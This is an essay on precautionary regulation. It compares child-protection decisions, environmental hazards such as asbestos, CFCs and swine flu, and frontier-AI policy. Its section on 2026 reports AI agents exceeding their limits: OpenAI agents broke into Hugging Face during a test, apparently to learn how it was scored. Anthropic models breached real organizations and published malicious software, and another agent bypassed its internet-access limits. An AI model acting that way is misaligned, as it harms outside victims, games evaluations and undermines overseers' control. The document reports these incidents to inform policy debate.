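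The invented figure for home visits may also be too generous. Gross and Baron studied services provided without removing the child, from food bank referrals to drug treatment and parenting classes, and found mostly small effects that could have been due to chance. At a risk of 7.5 per cent, visits costing 0.2 units must prevent at least 27 per cent of the loss to be worthwhile. Some programmes may achieve this. Olds and others found in a trial that nurses' visits to new mothers reduced child neglect.

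None of these results applies directly to the two-week-old girl, because the Illinois and Michigan studies covered school-age children. Younger children may do better in care. In Michigan the gains were larger for children aged ten or under, and Bald and others found substantial gains for girls under six, though Gross and Baron think gaps in the data could have biased that finding.

Most of the borderline children in Michigan also went home within two years, so the study is poor evidence about adoption. Family Law's *Holding the risk* (2017) reports a lecture in which Lord Justice McFarlane, an English appeal judge, said the courts probably strike the right balance in most cases. He worried most that judges believe adoption provides far better care than any alternative, which may be untrue for some children.

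### Three measures for one model

The same rule can be applied to a frontier model that might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The figures in this table are invented too.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss it prevents | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test and report | $1 million | 5 per cent | 0.002 per cent |
| Three-month delay in release | $500 million | 20 per cent | 0.25 per cent |
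| Ban on the model | $40 billion | 80 per cent | 5 per cent |

Informed people can disagree enormously about the probability. Some of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the chance of a major outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less, while others put it at 1 per cent or more. That range is a realistic guide to how much people can disagree, although the forecasters were not estimating the danger from a single model.

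If a similar group disagreed that much about this model, someone who put the risk at 0.005 per cent and someone who put it at 1 per cent should both support the reporting duty and oppose the ban, but they would disagree about the delay. A fall in a person's estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, like the one in the median forecast after Hong's trial, would be enough to turn a supporter of the delay into an opponent.

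The BenchPress paper puts the cost of an evaluation in the thousands of dollars, which suggests what reporting might cost. Forty evaluations at $5,000 each would cost $200,000, or 0.2 per cent of SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in computing. Outside auditors, lawyers and laboratory trials would add to that, perhaps considerably.

The cost of a delay is harder to estimate because much of it falls on users. The order of June 2026 kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 18 days. If 200 million people had each lost 10 cents' worth of use a day, they would have lost $360 million in total, not including Anthropic's lost sales. But many users could have switched to a rival model and lost almost nothing.

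The loss from a ban depends on everything the model would have done if it had stayed on sale. Estimating that loss requires forecasting the model's benefits, which is no easier than forecasting disasters.

OSHA could estimate the cost of its benzene rule but not the benefit. If an industry witness was right that the rule would prevent at most two deaths in its first six years, the $266 million investment alone came to at least $133 million per death prevented.

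Officials can also be wrong about how much of the loss a measure prevents. A reporting duty prevents nothing if nobody reads the reports. A delay helps only if someone uses the three months, for example to repair the software that the model could attack. A ban in one country may do little if a company elsewhere soon releases something equivalent. If the ban in the table prevented only 20 per cent of the loss, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of that loss were above 20 per cent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI would probably raise the risk of extinction, restrictions aimed at that risk have a negative *e* and could not be justified at any probability of extinction.

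The rule is least helpful for the very largest dangers. If the loss were a thousand times greater, the ban would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.005 per cent, instead of 5 per cent. Anyone who assumes a large enough disaster can therefore justify almost any measure, however unlikely the disaster is. Someone else can do the same with benefits, by assuming that the model would cure most cancers. The answer then depends more on the assumed stakes than on any evidence about the model.

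### Waiting in order to learn

So far the calculation has assumed that officials must decide once and for all. They can often wait, learn more and then choose, which is especially valuable if one of the choices is permanent. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses this problem for wilderness. People who preserve a valley this year can still build on it next year, but they can't get the wilderness back once they have built on it. Economists call the advantage of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

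Suppose a developer is thinking of publishing a model's weights. In these invented figures, publication is worth 10 units if the model is safe and costs 50 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 10 per cent. Publishing now is worth 4 units on average:

(0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4

If the developer waits a year, the benefit of a safe model falls to 8 units because people have gone without it. But if tests during that year reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer can publish only a safe one:

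0.9 × 8 = 7.2

Waiting is therefore better, although publishing now would also be worthwhile on average. Waiting a year loses 1.8 units, but the information gained is worth 5. Because this comparison uses only average results, the developer doesn't have to be risk-averse to prefer waiting.

The value of waiting depends on how well the tests identify dangerous models. If the tests reveal nothing, waiting and then publishing is worth only 2.2 units, so the developer should publish now. If they never raise false alarms but miss some dangerous models, they must catch more than 36 per cent of the dangerous models for the wait to be worthwhile. A regulator who wants a delay should therefore be able to say what anyone will learn from it.

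The main objection is that people also lose benefits permanently when they wait. A patient who dies during the year won't benefit from a drug that the model helps discover afterwards. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as when people buy equipment that has only one use. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay can mean missing a critical opportunity.

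These objections are right, but they don't make the two sides equal. Reversibility is a matter of degree, as the forum post also argues. A developer that waits a year to publish a model loses a year of benefits but can still publish it, while one that publishes can never recover the copies. The difference is much smaller for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Anthropic was able to shut down Fable 5 for everyone, so a developer can release such a model and still withdraw it later, although withdrawal can't undo harm that has already happened.

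In family cases, temporary foster care can rule out some later options, even though it appears to keep them open. After the mother in *N (A Child)* had been apart from her son for three months, the Court of Appeal didn't feel able simply to send him home. The two-week-old girl would lose less if her father moved out than if she went into foster care, and the council could see whether he kept to the arrangement.

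### Who bears the loss

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, which can lead to conclusions that hardly anyone would accept. If good foster care improves a child's life in other ways, as the maths scores in Michigan suggest, she could benefit from being removed even when she doesn't need protection. A council that considered only the child would then remove her however safe her home was. Counting her parents' grief would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out. English law avoids the problem by requiring proof of the threshold criteria before a judge weighs anything, so the state can't take a child merely because someone else would bring her up better.

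If a court wrongly removes the two-week-old girl, she and her parents bear nearly all the loss. If it wrongly leaves her at home, she bears most of it. She is the only one who could lose badly from either mistake, and the only one who can't tell the judge what she wants. The social worker loses much less, but people will probably blame her if the baby dies at home, and may never find out if the baby is taken from a safe family. That gives her a personal reason to recommend removal even when it isn't better for the child.

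A wrongful ban on a model hurts its developer's shareholders and staff first. Its users lose a tool, and the public loses whatever those users would have made with it. When officials wrongly allow a dangerous model, many of the victims may be people who never used it, such as patients in a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help. They had no say in the release, and may get little compensation if the damage exceeds what the developer owns. This is a reason to give their losses more weight than the company's, since the company chose to take the risk and expected to profit from it.

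Companies have a legitimate interest in being left alone, and an official who can close a business on a hunch could also use that power to punish critics. But a company's claim is weaker than a parent's, because money can make up for most of what a firm loses. If a government learned that it had banned a safe model, it could pay the developer for the lost sales and let it start selling again. No payment would give a mother back her daughter's first five years. The daughter also has her own right to family life, and a product has no comparable right.

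The usual reply is that AI developers are not all large companies. A reporting duty that costs $1 million a year takes 0.2 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 20 per cent from one that earns $5 million. Some developers are students or volunteers who publish their work for free. Their claim is closer to an individual's than to a corporation's, because a ban would restrict what they can say and share as well as what they can sell.

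Legislators can meet much of this objection by exempting small developers, as SB 53 exempts them from its heaviest duties. But an exemption doesn't protect people who build on models that larger companies publish. If fear of liability led Meta to stop releasing open models, as Lofgren's argument suggests it might, a small firm might lose the model its product depended on, even though the law never applied to it. Users who can't afford a commercial service, or don't want to send patient records to one, would also be worse off.

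This is a strong argument against making the original developer pay for every misuse of an open model, but a much weaker one against requiring large developers to test a model before they publish it, since a test costs them little and they can't withdraw the model later.

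## Whether warning comes before the damage

People who would rather wait for harm before regulating don't usually want to wait for a disaster. They expect smaller harms or near misses to come first, early and clearly enough for the law to respond. People who want to act on predictions doubt this. They think a disaster may come without such warnings, or that nobody will notice them or act on them.

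The baby who died in Re J had earlier injuries, but her mother had kept her away from the health workers who might have noticed them. An early injury can serve as a warning that helps protect a child only if someone outside the family sees it and acts.

### Fourteen hazards and their first warnings

The best-known history of such warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). For each of 14 hazards, the agency asked experts when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it and what resulted. Doctors reported injuries from radiation in 1896. A clear warning about asbestos followed in 1898. Another came in 1974 about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

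*Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency chapter that compares the 14 histories, gives some support to the view that small harms come first. Six pollutants, including asbestos, benzene, radiation and sulphur dioxide, caused obvious short-term harm before anyone recognized the slower damage, sometimes decades before. But mad cow disease and the gases that destroy ozone gave no such sign, so the chapter warns against a general rule. A chemical that makes people ill at once may well do slower damage too, but the absence of immediate illness doesn't show that a chemical is safe.

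Even when a warning came early, authorities usually took years or decades to act effectively, and sometimes over a century. By the 1920s, experts had called for studies of deaths among asbestos workers, and the methods existed, but nobody monitored the workers' health systematically. The agency's director attributed such delays more to a lack of political will than to a lack of trustworthy information.

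Sometimes officials didn't look for the evidence they said was missing. Vets identified mad cow disease in 1986. The British government's early position relied partly on the belief that cows didn't pass the disease to their calves. Researchers began to test this only in 1989, and eventually found that cows did pass it on. Meanwhile, the government kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of danger.

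### How the agency chose its cases

All 14 cases are missed warnings. The editors invited industry to suggest examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but said they received no suitable ones. Maynard called this "a very odd statement" in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review for a medical journal. If a company abandons a drug because of a worrying laboratory result, nobody finds out whether the drug would have hurt anyone. We therefore can't know how often regulators get things right. Child protection agencies similarly can't find out whether the children they remove would have been harmed if they had stayed.

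The selection matters a great deal, because anyone who starts with a disaster and searches the records for an early warning will probably find one. Regulators have to decide which warnings to act on before they know which disasters will happen. The 14 histories don't show how often they would be right, because they don't show how many equally good warnings officials received in total. Officials who acted on every such warning would have been right 70 per cent of the time if there had been 20, but 1.4 per cent of the time if there had been 1,000.

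### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency acknowledged the gap and tried to fill it in a second volume in 2013. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

They accepted a case as genuine only if it passed two tests. A government had to have taken measures against the suspected risk, and later research had to give at least "high confidence", defined as 67 to 95 per cent, that the risk didn't exist. Four cases passed:

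- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener it wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
- The Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

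About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, for example, which critics had dismissed, had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, no government had acted, the critics had considered only one of several dangers, or the remedy carried risks of its own.

Hansen and Tickner's count doesn't establish their conclusion that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. They started from a list of complaints, so four out of 88 isn't the share of precautionary rules that prove mistaken. Finding that share would require following a sample drawn from all such rules. The count also depends on how they treat doubtful cases. If every unsettled risk turned out not to exist, and governments had regulated all of them, the total would rise from four to about 33.

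The Scientific Alliance, a group that campaigned against what it saw as excessive precaution, made a similar objection on Cambridge Network and called the confidence test subjective. It also complained that the agency treated the safety of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as an open question. However, Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. Their only reason for not counting the case as a false alarm is that no government restricted the vaccine.

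That is a reasonable way to count mistaken regulations, but it leaves out the damage false alarms do when no regulator acts on them. Vaccination rates in Britain, for example, fell because parents were frightened.

A follow-up paper, also called *Late lessons from early warnings*, gives two reasons why known missed warnings outnumber known false alarms. Health researchers use methods designed to avoid claiming an effect that isn't there, and short-term economic and political interests dominate decisions. Both are plausible, but Maynard's point suggests a third reason, that a disaster is much easier to see than an unnecessary rule.

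### The epidemic that never came

The swine flu programme was a mistake, but the officials had good reasons for it. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu in January 1976, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to the evidence officials had, a major epidemic had followed every new strain.

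In 1976, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population against swine flu and committed $135 million to producing the vaccine. About 40 million of 200 million Americans received it. The expected epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner report that the vaccination programme led to some deaths.

One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This was an if-then commitment, and in hindsight it would have been the best choice. Some experts say the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed the idea during a break and rejected it. They feared that too many people would fall ill before the vaccine reached them. In the 1957 epidemic, clinics had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

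The officials' objection applies to any plan to wait for a clearer warning, because the warning has to come before the harm by at least the time the response takes. Storing the vaccine would have shortened the response by removing the need to manufacture it during an epidemic, but the officials thought distribution alone would take too long.

### A treaty signed before the proof

Governments agreed to limit CFCs before they had proof of harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that these gases rise into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Other researchers had already proposed that chlorine there would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that can cause cancer.

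Richard Benedick, who negotiated the ozone treaty for the United States, described the evidence to the Senate (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years at existing levels of emissions. In 1985 British scientists had reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s, but most scientists considered this an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

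Governments signed the treaty in September 1987 anyway. In March 1988 an international panel established that CFCs and related chemicals were destroying ozone over Antarctica. It also found that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had already declined between 1969 and 1986.

So governments acted before they had proof, but the damage had already begun. Waiting to see a small loss of ozone before acting would also have given little useful warning over Antarctica. Chlorine there rose from 0.6 parts per billion to about two without any visible effect on ozone, and then ozone collapsed. American and Japanese satellites did not report the collapse because their software rejected readings far below the models' predictions.

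Benedick had a personal stake in the treaty's reputation, but later events largely support him. The original forecast was too optimistic, but it didn't need to be accurate because the parties expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90 as evidence accumulated. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

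The treaty is a good precedent for acting on a theory that researchers can test, but a weaker one for AI catastrophes, where Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has a testable theory.

### The model OpenAI held back

There has been a premature warning about AI too. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk, such as fake news and spam. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

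Hansen and Tickner wouldn't count this as a false alarm, because no government acted. The forecast about GPT-2 was still wrong, and five years later Casado cited it as a reason to doubt new warnings. But the fear was partly right, since criminals later used more capable models for scams. OpenAI's precaution was also reversible and did little harm, making researchers wait nine months for the full model.

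### Warnings and incidents in 2026

The events of 2026 allow a more direct test because warnings about hacking came before real break-ins. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as "High" in cyber capability at launch. OpenAI described the classification as a precaution in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.

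In May the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Using a measure developed by METR, the institute estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling about every four months.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they had attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

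On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. That month OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and that on 20 September another agent had bypassed limits on its internet access during training.

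| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent gets round limits on its internet access | 20 September | By 25 September |

The victim announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. A reporting deadline, such as the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, does little good until a developer notices what its model has done. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, because it generally treats a loss of control as reportable only if someone is hurt.

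### How companies and Washington responded

The companies responded first. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses didn't last long. On 3 September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, two days after saying it was the first model to reach "Critical", the level above "High". After the incident on 20 September, the company again paused training and other work with its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. In each case the company decided for itself when to stop and what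 would justify starting again.

Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's announcement. Work on the first, the FRONTIER Act, almost certainly began before the announcement. The second, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way of shutting them down. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 9 September two House members cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask a federal standards agency to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents.

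AI legislation did not move quickly in Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush it, and the next day President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. The House was in session for only one more week before the November elections.

The administration preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord can't be enforced in court. The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the leading AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

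Voters may have made a law more likely. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response. Democrats have also signalled that they will examine how companies disclose such incidents. But in early December, four and a half months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, the FRONTIER Act was still being redrafted and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

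### Two readings of the same events

People who favour waiting can claim that events went much as they expected. The first serious harms were break-ins at a few organizations, far short of a catastrophe. Hugging Face detected the largest one within days, developers stopped work that they had strong commercial reasons to continue, and members of Congress wrote bills.

Lawmakers also learned from the incidents that an attack can happen without any customer being involved, as the one on Hugging Face did. They might not have learned this from a forecast. Much of the debate in 2024 was about customers misusing a model after its release, and a law passed that year might have guarded mainly against them.

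People who favour acting on predictions can point to the same dates. OpenAI gave its model a "High" rating five months before the attack, and Congress passed nothing in that time. Anthropic's breaches began in April, but the public didn't hear of them for about three months. If Anthropic had caught and disclosed the first breach immediately, OpenAI might have checked its own tests before July.

Delay also does more harm when the technology is improving fast. If the institute's estimate of a four-month doubling time held, the tasks that models could reliably complete became about twice as long between Hugging Face's announcement and the start of December, and about five times as long between OpenAI's February rating and December.

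The first reading is more convincing about companies than about Congress. Developers responded within weeks, although OpenAI had another incident within a month of restarting its largest training run. Congress has so far responded with proposals, but it is too early to say it has failed, because Ball, writing on Hyperdimensional, was considering a period of six to 18 months, and the new Congress doesn't sit until January. Still, the delay is evidence against assuming that a frightening incident will quickly produce a law.

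The second reading has a weakness too. The February rating was a warning only about what a model could do. It would have justified closer supervision of the model, but an official who read it would have had little reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

### Harms with no small version

Computer break-ins range from one stolen password to a national power failure, so it isn't surprising that smaller ones came first. Other dangers may not follow this pattern. If someone used a model to make a contagious virus, the first success could cause an epidemic. Earlier attempts would probably fail in a private laboratory, and nobody outside it might ever hear of them. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is similar, because the first misuse would reveal the problem too late.

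The incidents of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how an AI-assisted epidemic would begin. They are also only the incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. A few known break-ins can't be used to estimate how often harm stays hidden until it is large, just as the agency's 14 disasters can't be used to estimate how often warnings are false.

If a danger has no small version, legislatures need early evidence other than injuries, such as new versions of Hong's trial or reports from synthetic DNA companies about suspicious orders, because a minor epidemic might never occur first.
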